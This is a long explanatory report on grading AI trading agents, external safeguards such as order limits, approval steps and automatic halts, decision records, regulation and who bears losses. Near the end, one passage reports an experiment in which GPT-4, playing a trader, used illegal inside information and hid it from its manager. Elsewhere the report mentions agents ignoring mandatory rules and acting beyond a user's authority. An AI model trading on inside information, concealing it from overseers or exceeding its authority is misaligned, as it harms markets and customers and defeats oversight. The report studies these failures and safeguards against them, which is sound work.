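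The time limit is a stronger objection. The harness stopped each turn after 300 seconds, and 70 percent of the agents' turns reached that limit. An agent had at most six turns, or half an hour, to interview the user, collect the data and build the backtest. Cao and colleagues accept that longer turns might let agents get further, so the success rate might be above zero for a customer who could wait until the next morning.

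Two finance experts examined 60 failed sessions and blamed the agent for 53, the simulated user for 3 and the grading for 4. Eight of the sessions used the model without tools, which could not run a backtest, but the experts blamed the agent for at least 45 of the other 52 failures. They could choose only among the agent, the user and the grading, so they may have blamed the agent for some failures caused by the time limit. Both were paid members of the research team, though neither had helped build the test.

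The best evidence that the tasks are possible is that a version of Claude Code with a memory eventually passed all ten, after failing each one at the first attempt. After each session, it received its scores and some of the reasons for them, edited its notes and tried the same task again. The tasks took between 12 and 132 sessions to pass, with a median of 34.5.

A new customer couldn't expect the same result, because the agent had many attempts at the same hidden strategy, and Cao and colleagues warn that the scores can leak information about it. The agent also learned what to submit, such as a list of trades with prices. Some of the original failures may have happened because it didn't know this, and clearer instructions might prevent them.

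The last veto the agent passed was usually the one against ambiguity, which requires every rule in the strategy to have a single clear definition. The customer's instruction to sell Halden Foods after a 5 percent drop would probably fail it, because it doesn't say what price the drop is measured from. Of the 42 practice sessions that failed only one veto, 28 failed this one. An undefined selling rule can lead to the wrong order, even if the agent passes every other veto.

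### Penalties that grow with the error

An examiner can also subtract points according to the seriousness of each error. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, did this for 230 financial questions based on real requests, which they put to 18 combinations of model and harness. A checklist for each question awards up to 100 points for what the answer gets right. Errors then carry penalties, and the worst errors also trigger a severity cap, a maximum score for any answer that contains them:

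final score = the smaller of the cap and (points earned − penalties)

The score can't fall below zero. Suppose a customer asks whether Halden beat its earnings forecast and whether to buy the stock, and the answer earns 92 points before penalties. Its final score depends on the kind of error it contains:

| Error | Invented example | Penalty | Cap | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | None | 92 |
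| Minor | The answer gives the wrong year for Halden's founding. | 3 | None | 89 |
| Major | It misstates the sales growth that supports its argument. | 12 | None | 80 |
| Critical | It uses last quarter's earnings and wrongly concludes that Halden beat the forecast. | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| Fundamental | It takes "beating the forecast" to mean earning less than analysts expected. | 80 | 20 | 12 |

*AgenticFinBench* has no vetoes. Under a rule like the one in *FinCosmos*, the score would be 0 if a veto covered the error.

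The 25-point penalty for the critical error leaves 67 points, and the cap lowers the score to 60. This cap prevents good writing and sound background research from making up for a wrong conclusion. It affects only answers that earned more than 85 points before the penalty, since the penalty already brings the others down to 60 or less. The cap of 20 has no effect on an answer with a single fundamental error, because the 80-point penalty already leaves at most 20.

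Graders deduct points only once for related errors, but unrelated errors add up. Four unrelated minor errors lower the score as much as one major error. Eleven minor errors would lower the 92-point answer to 59, just below the version with the wrong conclusion.

In one case, an agent called DuMate described what a cryptocurrency fund invests in and earned 92.5 points. But it attributed the fund's fee to active stock picking, when the fund follows an index. The graders counted this as a major error and lowered the score to 80.5.

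The penalty is more debatable in a second case, where Kimi K3 compared two gold investments and advised most individual investors to put 70 to 80 percent in one and the rest in the other. The checklist classed such specific advice as a critical error, which lowered the score from 89.89 to 60, although the fact check found no invented claims among the answer's 68 factual statements. People could disagree about whether this advice is worse than a false statement about a fund's strategy. A language model had set the severity of the error before seeing any answers.

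Penalties for false claims also changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a harness called Pi, ranked first on the checklists alone but fell to fourth after penalties lowered its score by an average of 7.58 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. Only 0.62 percent of DeepSeek's claims were both false and unsupported by its research, but its answers contained about 127 claims each, so 42 percent of the answers included at least one such claim.

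When the penalties reversed the ranking of two answers, experts agreed with the penalised scores in 66 percent of cases and with the original scores in 20 percent. A flat penalty of eight points per false claim matched the experts' verdict in only 55 percent, which suggests that grading errors by severity is worthwhile. The points still don't measure financial harm, because an answer with the same critical error loses 25 points whether the customer plans to invest $2,000 or their life savings.

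### Correct steps after a wrong figure

One wrong figure can make every later result wrong, even if the agent does the rest perfectly. For example, the agent that bought Halden shares did so because its data tool still showed the previous quarter's earnings. If an examiner awards 20 points for each of five steps and allows carry-forward credit, the agent still earns the points for any later step it carried out correctly using its earlier wrong answer.

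| Step | What the agent did | Ordinary points | With carry-forward credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the company | Found Halden Foods | 20 | 20 |
| Find the latest earnings | Used $1.12 instead of $0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the forecast | Found $1.08 | 20 | 20 |
| Compare them | Calculated a 3.7 percent beat | 0 | 20 |
| Decide and size the order | Bought 54 shares, within the $2,000 limit | 0 | 20 |
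| Total | | 40 | 80 |

The score of 80 describes the agent's skills better, because the agent made one mistake and a developer who fixed the earnings data would probably fix the whole run. But the customer had ruled out buying after an earnings miss, so the order was wrong, and a score of 80 would be a poor reason to let the agent trade.

Few financial tests seem to give carry-forward credit, which is credit for a later step calculated correctly from an earlier wrong figure. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), agents follow experts' guidance to write checklists for grading financial research. Three analysts compared these checklists with expert-written ones from three existing tests, without knowing which was which, and one noted that neither kind gave carry-forward credit. *AgenticFinBench* addresses part of the same problem by counting related errors only once.

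The analysts also disagreed about how much the intermediate steps should count. One favoured giving credit for each step because "when a mistake happens, a grader can see where". Another objected that a flat list of steps rewards progress instead of a usable result. On one question, an answer that stopped halfway and contained nothing useful to the user would still have earned half the points.

### Good work that never arrives

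An agent can finish its analysis but fail to submit it properly. In *Investor's Last Exam*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 86 stock research assignments. Models had two hours per assignment and up to three attempts to submit. The main score counted the last answer available, even if the model had never submitted it. The strict score was zero unless the model had submitted its answer in a valid format.

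| Model | Last available answer | Valid submission required |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.9 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.4 | 47.7 |
| Step 5 Preview | 55.1 | 34.5 |

Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, lost no points under the strict rule. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from third place to eighth. Hunyuan stopped without submitting in 17 runs, about a fifth of the total, which is enough to explain nearly all of its 12.7-point drop. On five assignments, Claude Opus 5.5 used all three attempts without making a valid submission.

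An analysis that is never submitted is as useless as a late one to a customer who needs an answer before the market closes. But this may be one of the easier faults for a developer to fix, because software could submit the last draft or correct the format. Comparing the two scores shows how much of a model's failure comes from delivery and how much from the analysis.

A well-argued answer can also contain a bad forecast. On one Tesla assignment, three models earned full marks for their supporting analysis but none for their forecasts of deliveries, revenue and profit margin, all of which missed the actual results. The reasoning may still have been sound, since later events can upset a sensible forecast. Scoring the two separately gives credit for good analysis even when bad luck spoils the forecast, and still records that the forecast was wrong.

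Partial credit can reward a forecast for being precise when it is wrong. For an assignment on Amazon's cloud business, the original rules gave points for a narrow forecast range. Qwen 3.8 27B's range did not include the actual revenue but received 15.8 points for being narrow. Experts then changed the rule so that the score for a range also depended on its accuracy. The model's revised range missed the actual revenue again and received no points.

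Look-ahead, the use of information from after the cutoff date, may also not show up in a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1 when it used a database that blocked later documents and 68.3 when it searched the open web. But 57 percent of the web runs contained sources from after the cutoff, including some that reported the Tesla deliveries and Microsoft revenue the model was supposed to forecast. The scores were nearly the same, so an examiner has to check the dates of the sources separately.

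### When professionals disagree

All these rules depend on the examiner knowing what a good answer looks like. The three analysts in the checklist comparison reached the same verdict on only 23 of 45 questions, and experts comparing two answers in *AgenticFinBench* agreed with each other about 71 percent of the time. An agent graded against one professional's opinion can therefore lose points for a conclusion that another professional would defend.

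Experts agree more on narrower questions. In *AgenticFinBench*, they agreed 86 percent of the time on whether an answer met a checklist requirement and 93 percent of the time on whether the agent's research supported a claim. Veto checks therefore work best for narrow questions, such as whether the data postdate the cutoff or the trades add up to the reported return, and are poorly suited to broad judgments such as whether Halden is a good investment.

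Some questions have more than one right answer. Suppose that in another quarter Halden reports earnings of $1.00 a share, or $1.10 before a one-off legal cost. Analysts forecast $1.02 on the first measure and $1.08 on the second. The company missed the first forecast and beat the second, and either comparison is legitimate if the agent explains which it used. Comparing $1.00 with $1.08 would be a mistake, because the figures measure different things. The checklists from Lee and colleagues can handle such cases by listing an accepted value for each measure and rejecting answers that mix the two.

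Expert answer keys can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues found errors in three of the 45 expert checklists. One listed two Intel divisions as losing revenue in 2024, when both had grown. Another, about the restaurant chain Shake Shack, subtracted costs from a profit measure that excludes them. Two of the three analysts noticed both mistakes. The third didn't mention either and preferred the faulty Shake Shack checklist because of how it distributed the points.

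An error in the answer key does more damage under a strict grading rule. With partial credit, a correct answer loses a few points. If a single mismatch fails the whole answer, an agent that answered all 45 questions correctly would pass only 42, or 93 percent, because the key is wrong on the other three.

Setting the allowed margin of error also takes judgment. One analyst complained that a 1 percent tolerance could hide the use of the wrong number of days in a company's financial year. Using 365 days for a 52-week year, which has 364, changes the result by only about 0.3 percent. Cao and colleagues allow a difference of 0.02 (two percentage points) when they check drawdowns. A reported drawdown of 19.5 percent would match a true one of 21 percent, even though only the true figure would trigger a 20 percent stop. A wide tolerance is reasonable for a background figure but risky for one that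 triggers a trade.

### Succeeding every time

An agent may pass a test once and fail the same test the next day. The measure pass^k, read "pass to the k", is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the formula is the same as for a chain of steps:

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 35 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 99.9 percent, but that figure matters only when someone can discard the failed attempts.

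Examiners can estimate pass^k without assuming that every task is equally hard. If an agent succeeds in c of n sessions on a task, they count the groups of k sessions that contain only successes and divide by the number of possible groups:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of three sessions. Only one of the three possible pairs consists of two successes, so pass^2 is one third. The only group of three includes the failure, so pass^3 is zero. The examiners then average pass^k over all tasks.

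Pass^3, the chance that an agent succeeds on all three attempts at a task, can distinguish agents that have the same average score. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others, while a second succeeds half the time on every task. Both have a success rate of 50 percent, but pass^3 is 50 percent for the first and 12.5 percent for the second. An owner could safely give the first agent the tasks it always handles, but the second is unreliable on every task.

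A useful choice of k is the number of times the agent will run before anybody reviews its work. An agent that runs the same check on 20 mornings a month has to succeed 99.5 percent of the time to have a 90 percent chance of a month without a failure. Three test sessions per task are too few to establish that reliability.

The pass^k score also depends on what counts as success. In *FinCosmos*, it was zero for every agent and every k because no session passed, so it added no information. Like accuracy, pass^k also counts a rejected order and an emptied account as equal failures.

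### Choosing a rule for the decision

*Standard Benchmarks Fail*, a 2025 position paper by Chen and colleagues, argues that evaluators should judge financial agents on risk before performance. Accuracy scores and trading returns can hide dangers such as invented facts, outdated information and prompts that manipulate the agent.

A calculation with the severity caps supports this argument. Suppose one agent scores 90 on 98 percent of its answers and 60 on the other 2 percent, which contain critical errors. The cap takes 30 points off each of those answers but lowers the agent's average by only 0.6 points, to 89.4. A second agent always scores 89 and never makes a critical error. The first agent ranks higher, although it would make 20 critical errors in 1,000 answers. A risk-first evaluation would reject the first agent, or at least report its critical errors separately, before comparing averages.

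An agent that never trades can't make a bad trade, so an agent must meet a minimum standard of usefulness as well as pass tests of risk. Risk tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

Partial credit is more useful than a pass-or-fail grade for improving an agent. All 150 sessions in *FinCosmos* received the same final verdict, but the scores before the vetoes were about 37 for Codex and Claude Code and 22 for Gemini CLI and Kimi Code. The agent with a memory depended on such detail, because pass-or-fail grading would have given it more than 30 identical failures on a typical task and no indication of what to change.

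The same scores would mislead a customer. Claude Opus 5.5 without tools scored 20.2, just below two of the agents, although it had no data and could not run a backtest. Most of its points came from describing a strategy well and communicating clearly.

| Decision | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| A developer wants to know what to repair. | Points for each step, with carry-forward credit |
| A firm is choosing a research assistant whose work an analyst will check. | Severity penalties and caps, with a separate count of critical errors |
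| A firm needs reports that feed directly into its software. | No credit without a valid, punctual submission |
| An owner is considering letting an agent trade alone. | Vetoes for the errors that could cause serious loss, then pass^k over many runs |

The analyst in the second case must be able to spot the remaining errors, which is hard when an agent has misread its instructions but produced a tidy spreadsheet. For the owner in the last case, the vetoes should cover a short list of facts that software can check, such as whether the earnings are from the right quarter, whether the order follows the customer's instruction and whether the largest possible loss is within the limit. A spelling mistake in the report shouldn't be on that list, but a missing protective put should, even if the rest of the order is correct.

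## Which safeguards exist outside the model, and what the rules require

An owner can write "never put more than $2,000 into one stock" in an agent's prompt, but the model may misread the rule or fail to follow it. In the LiveMACE paper-trading test, GPT-5.4 followed mandatory rules in its instructions only 68 percent of the time. Software between the model and the broker can apply the same rule to every order, whatever reasons the agent gives. But this software catches only the mistakes it is programmed to check for, so it needs a separate check for each kind of mistake.

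### Limits on size and limits on loss

The simplest pre-trade limit blocks any order worth more than a set maximum. A $5,000 limit would stop the $80,000 order for Halden Foods that an agent sends when it confuses shares with dollars. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents that make payments, lists unit mistakes among the ways an agent can reason correctly about a trade and still send the wrong transaction. These mistakes are often large enough for such a limit to catch, but it would miss smaller ones.

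With a maximum-loss limit, software calculates the most the account could lose on an order and rejects the order if that amount is above the limit. The calculation is exact for options held to expiry. A $1,000 limit would allow a put spread that can lose $400, but would reject the same trade without its protective put because the loss could then reach $9,900.

A spread can also lose its protection after the agent sends the order, if the exchange fills only the put that the agent is selling. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the worst loss on each option separately as well as on the whole order. Taken literally, this check would also block the safe spread, because the put it sells could lose nearly $10,000 on its own. One project they examined, alpaca-options-agent, sends both options as a single order, so the exchange can't fill one without the other.

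Maximum-loss limits don't account for how likely the loss is. Fifty Halden shares bought at $40 would lose $2,000 only if the price fell to zero, yet a $1,000 cap would block the purchase the customer asked for. A $2,000 cap would allow it, but would also allow five of the put spreads, which lose the full $2,000 if their underlying stock finishes below $95. These limits can also fail to catch an error in leverage. A position backed by $1,000 can lose about $1,000 at either 5 or 20 times leverage, but at 20 times a much smaller fall in price causes that loss.

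| Error | A check that stops it | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders 2,000 shares instead of $2,000 of stock. | Limit on order value | Format check |
| It leaves out the protective put. | Maximum-loss limit | Limit on order value |
| It enters leverage of 20 instead of 5. | Cap on leverage | Maximum-loss limit |
| It sends a second order because the reply to the first was lost. | Check for duplicates | Limit on each order separately |
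| It buys Halden because it used last quarter's earnings. | Check on the date of the figure | Any limit on size, loss or leverage |

The purchase in the last row is legal, affordable and within every limit, and it is still wrong.

Limits also block good trades. If an agent has already placed the ten orders it is allowed in a day, the limit could reject a sale that would have cut a loss. A developer could exempt orders that reduce a position, but the exemption would also allow a mistaken sale. For example, an agent that means to sell its latest purchase of 50 Halden shares could mistake its total holding for that purchase and sell all 1,050.

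### What 26 options-trading systems enforce

In their October 2026 audit, Wang and Saxena examined which safeguards options-trading systems have. They scored all eight brokers' agent interfaces they found, two academic systems, seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars on GitHub, and nine less popular projects picked to cover a variety of designs. A safeguard got full credit only if something outside the language model enforced it. A rule in the prompt, or a check the agent could switch off, got partial credit.

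| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Need no human step | Can reach unlimited loss | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Popular open-source projects | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Less popular projects | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Ten of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce a pre-trade limit, but six of those ten are little-used projects that Wang and Saxena chose for their designs. Among the brokers and popular projects, only 4 of 15 enforce one. The two systems with the most safeguards, which have zero and three stars, each enforce 8 of the 18 in the audit. No broker enforces more than three.

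Only 4 of the 22 systems calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before sending an order. A size limit is a poor substitute, because an agent that sells a single call without owning the shares has placed a small order, but the possible loss is unlimited. Four of the 13 systems that can incur unlimited losses have a size limit.

Software from the broker Webull contains controls on the value and quantity of orders, but the code that checks option orders never uses them. Knight Capital had a similar fault in 2012, when its $2 million limit on an account wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders.

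The audit shows which orders the documented software would accept, but it doesn't measure how often agents send dangerous ones. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing real money. They worked from public documents and code, so a broker may have checks that it doesn't describe publicly. A broker's margin requirements would also limit how many uncovered calls a small account could sell, though not how much each could lose. One person scored the first systems and language models helped score the rest, but the paper doesn't measure how closely a second scorer would agree.

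Brokers could remove the worst case fairly easily. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, requires brokers to assess each customer's experience and finances before approving them for particular kinds of options trading. At most of the brokers in the audit, the agent inherits that approval, although the broker assessed the customer and not the software. Wang and Saxena suggest a separate, lower approval level for agents that excludes uncovered options. This would rule out unlimited losses at six of the eight brokers without any change to the agents. However, it would also stop experienced customers who understand the risk from using an agent to sell uncovered options.

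### Asking a person first

Only 3 of the 26 systems require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration. Another 7 have an approval or confirmation step, but the agent can complete it by itself, it is off by default, or a setting can remove it.

Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require the customer's approval, but orders placed through them can still carry unlimited loss, because the customer can approve any order that the account permits. Approval prevents a mistake only if the customer notices it. A put spread without its protective put looks like a routine order that brings in money. A screen that read "Sell 1 put, receive $320" would give the customer no reason to hesitate, whereas one that showed "Largest possible loss: $9,680" would.

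Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker calculate this figure and show it in the request. They also want the request to reach the customer through a channel the agent doesn't control, and the approval to apply only to that exact order. Otherwise an agent could describe one order to the customer and send another.

Even a good approval screen becomes less useful when it appears too often. If an agent proposes ten orders a day and one in 200 is seriously wrong, the customer sees a bad one about once a month. Most people would soon stop reading carefully. A request that arrives at night may also wait until the price has moved. It would probably work better for software to handle ordinary orders and ask the customer only about unusual ones, such as the first option trade or any order above a chosen amount.

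### Separating the proposal from the authorisation

Approval screens, limits and other checks fail if the agent can send an order without passing through them. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose a design in which the agent never has the power to trade. For the Halden purchase it would work as follows:

1. The agent submits a structured proposal to buy $2,000 of Halden for a named account, with a reference to the customer's instruction.
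2. A separate program, with no language model in it, checks the agent's identity, the customer's instruction, the current limits and any approvals that the order needs.
3. If everything passes, the program issues a token, a signed digital permit. It expires after a set time, works once and covers only that exact order.
4. The software that sends orders compares the token with the order and refuses anything that doesn't match.

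If the agent makes a unit error after step 3 and tries to order $80,000 of stock, the token doesn't match the order. The design also helps when a reply is lost, because a second attempt fails if the first order went through and used up the token, but the token still works if that order never arrived.

Gong and colleagues tested the design on 36 requests that it should refuse and 8 that it should allow, drawn from corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Some of the 36 exceeded the amount limit, relied on expired instructions or lacked approvals. When the agent had direct access to the execution software, all 36 went through. When the software that runs the agent performed common checks itself, 20 went through. The separated design refused all 36, and every version allowed the 8 valid requests.

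These tests did not use a language model. The researchers wrote the requests in advance, and they point out that a score of exactly zero is expected when a check is mandatory. The results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how many bad orders it would stop in a real firm.

The design also doesn't check whether an allowed trade is a good idea. An agent that uses last quarter's earnings would still submit a valid proposal to buy Halden and receive a token. A developer could have the program check that the earnings and the forecast are for the same quarter, but the program couldn't check a judgment such as whether Halden's new factory will succeed.

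Gong and colleagues also want the program to refuse an order whenever it can't verify something important. A customer may therefore be unable to sell if the program breaks down. They recommend that firms set up a manual process for placing orders in advance, with its own approvals and records, so that staff don't improvise a way around the checks during an outage.

### Halting agents in a falling market

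Some safeguards have to work faster than a language model can respond. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents in their other paper, which introduces a rating system called FARSIGHT. None of the designs describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. TradingAgents, the most popular of them, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

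Seven of the 15 designs have published code, and none of the seven enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. The missing limits are less alarming because none of the seven contains code to send orders to a broker. They become dangerous when somebody connects one of these systems to a real account and assumes that the code does what the paper describes. The QuantAgent paper, for example, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the published code has neither.

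Wang and Saxena then simulated what might happen if many such agents owned the same stock. Their main assumptions were:

- The market trades one stock for an hour. Its true value stays at $100, and other traders buy whenever the price is lower.
- Each of 400 agents holds 300 shares, worth $12 million in total, and makes a decision every four minutes. An agent that sells gets rid of its whole holding in one order.
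- The chance that an agent sells comes from real answers by a language model to 108 invented market situations, each asked three times.
- An outside seller unloads 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without any agents, this pushes the price down 9.2 percent before it recovers, much like the US "flash crash" of 2010.

The table shows how far the price fell, on average, at its lowest point.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
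|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no safeguards | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, automatic halt | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, hard limits | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

DeepSeek tended to sell once the price had fallen and its position was losing money, so each round of sales set off more. Luna didn't trade on price changes alone and made no difference. The 17.3 percent figure therefore applies to one model, not to trading agents in general.

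The automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually fast within a minute. The hard limits stop an agent from holding more than 300 shares, and from trading at all once it has lost 3 percent of the value of a full position. Either safeguard alone removed the agents' effect on the crash. The pause that US exchanges already apply to large stocks helped less. With that pause in place, the DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9 percent. Halts and limits outside the model also reduced the damage when the simulated agents reacted to false news.

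The limits freeze an agent's position instead of selling it. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with a stop-loss that sold at a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale lowered the price and triggered other agents' stops. Yet a fixed stop would have reduced losses for the DXAP agents. Both results can be right, because the DXAP calculation assumed that selling didn't move the price, which is reasonable for one small account but not for hundreds of agents selling the same stock at once.

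The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the price fell 35.9 percent. It fell 13.3 percent when each agent had its own schedule, with one to ten minutes between decisions, and 12.8 percent with a mixture of the three models. Real agents are more likely to resemble the last two cases, since they run on different schedules and models.

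The simulation also favors the safeguards because the price always returns towards $100, so an agent that waits gets its money back. In a real market the stock might keep falling, and a halted agent couldn't sell. Wang and Saxena partly tested this by cutting the stock's true value by 8 percent. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held the stock. But the price still had a fixed value to return to, which real traders can't count on.

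Halts interrupt ordinary trading too. In a simulated hour with no crash, the halt stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents were unable to place new orders for about 24 minutes of the hour. A less sensitive trigger lowered the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and still kept crashes close to the level seen without agents. Sudden jumps are more common in real prices than in the simulation's random noise, so false halts could be more common in practice.

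### Reconstructing a single decision

After a loss, somebody has to find out why the agent placed the order. Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. They list five things the records must contain, shown here for the Halden purchase.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their sources and times | Earnings of $1.12 a share for April–June, received from the data provider at 7:02 a.m. |
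| The agent's stated reasoning | "Earnings beat the forecast of $1.05." |
| The link between the order and its purpose | An order for 50 shares under the customer's instruction of 3 May, within the $2,000 limit |
| Model version and settings | The exact model, prompt and software version in use that morning |
| Human involvement | The customer approved the order at 9:31 a.m. |

A full record would also include the notes the agent read from memory and the broker's confirmation of the fill. In an Nvidia trade invented by Ren and colleagues, the agent ordered 1,000 shares but the broker filled only 800. The confirmation would show at once why the agent's records had 200 shares too many.

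The agent's own reasoning is the easiest item to collect but the least reliable. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers had GPT-4 play a trader and gave it illegal inside information. More often than not, the model traded on the information and hid this when it reported to its manager, so a reviewer who had only its explanation would have found nothing wrong.

None of the studies in the survey records all five items, and the closest record three. For example, the trading contest Alpha Arena kept the inputs, the reasoning and the link to each order, and the design by Gong and colleagues keeps the link, the approvals and the version of the rules in force. Ren and colleagues call their classification provisional, partly because they could read some studies only in summary. The survey also covers published research, and a bank's internal records may be more complete.

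The missing items matter most when the order looks normal. If an agent mistakenly buys Halden on last quarter's earnings, the order is valid and the stated reason is plausible. The reviewer can find the error quickly if the record shows which quarter the earnings figure is from. If the record also lists the notes the agent read, the reviewer can find any later orders that relied on the false belief that Halden had beaten its forecast.

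Running the agent again is weaker evidence. In another experiment in the survey, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs 50 to 96 percent of the time. If a second run gives a different answer, the reviewer can't tell whether something has changed or the model is inconsistent.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the main rule on automatic checks is the SEC's market access rule, which the agency used against Knight Capital. It applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires these brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a check that the customer's agent can switch off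 would presumably not count. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The rule covers several errors in the table of checks, including the $80,000 order and the duplicate purchase. But its financial limits are meant to limit the broker's own exposure. FINRA's *Market Access* describes the rule's wider aim as protecting brokers, other market participants and the financial system. An agent that spends $2,000 of a customer's own cash on the wrong stock threatens none of these, and its order can pass every required check.

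The European Union regulates algorithmic trading more directly. Its RTS 6 standards, in force since 2018, require investment firms to test their algorithms, apply pre-trade controls, monitor trading in real time, keep records and have a kill function that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the EU's markets regulator reads these duties, and several points matter for trading agents:

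- Human approval doesn't exempt a firm. If software chooses the price, quantity or timing of an order, this is algorithmic trading even when a trader has to confirm it. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, provided that software doesn't determine the order.
- A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the rules. It must also be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.
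- The firm must test again after any material change. ESMA's examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing a data feed, and it warns that many small changes can add up to a material one.

Retesting is harder when an agent runs on another company's model. Ren and colleagues note that suppliers update these models, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is using. The firm would need either a fixed version or a way to detect changes.

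ESMA's briefing isn't binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect (*ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*). The duties fall on investment firms, not on a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account. Under the briefing, a firm is responsible for orders it executes even when another market participant's algorithm generated them. This could matter to brokers that accept customers' agents, though the briefing's example involves two firms.

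US banks have less specific guidance. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. Banks should still use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need, according to *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the software company Roval AI that quotes the relevant footnote.

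The exclusion may have little practical effect. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), and it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026). KPMG also reports that the regulators plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including agentic AI. In Britain, by contrast, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority applies its model risk principles to every model that informs business decisions, including AI.

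Other authorities have addressed trading agents specifically. Ren and colleagues cite a December 2025 FINRA report that warned of agents acting beyond a user's authority and called for testing, monitoring and human oversight. In April 2026, the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it was using simulations to study whether AI agents might herd during a crisis, as agents in DX Terminal Pro did when they rushed to buy the same token. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated trading by agents at registered brokers. None of these steps created a binding rule.

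### Who bears a customer's loss

If an agent makes a bad trade in a retail account, the customer usually bears the loss. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the published terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull in August and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood, for example, doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, and its terms make customers assume all risk for those agents' trades.

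The insurance that protects US brokerage accounts doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad trades. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't cover a fall in the value of an investment or losses from bad advice. If an agent misreads an instruction and buys a stock that crashes, SIPC doesn't cover the loss because the shares are still in the customer's account.

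These terms don't settle every dispute. They can't remove a broker's duties under the market access rule, and a customer might have a stronger case if the broker's own software sent an order twice. Finder reviewed the terms before Robinhood launched its built-in agents. A customer who uses the built-in agents hasn't brought in outside software, so Robinhood has a weaker argument that it has no control over the agent.

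Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. This may show that the agent made a mistake, but under the company's terms the customer still bears the loss. The separate account offers more dependable protection, because an agent that can't borrow or sell uncovered options can't lose more than the customer put into the account. Wang and Saxena recommend that the cap on such an account also cover borrowing, and that the agent never draw on money in the owner's main account.
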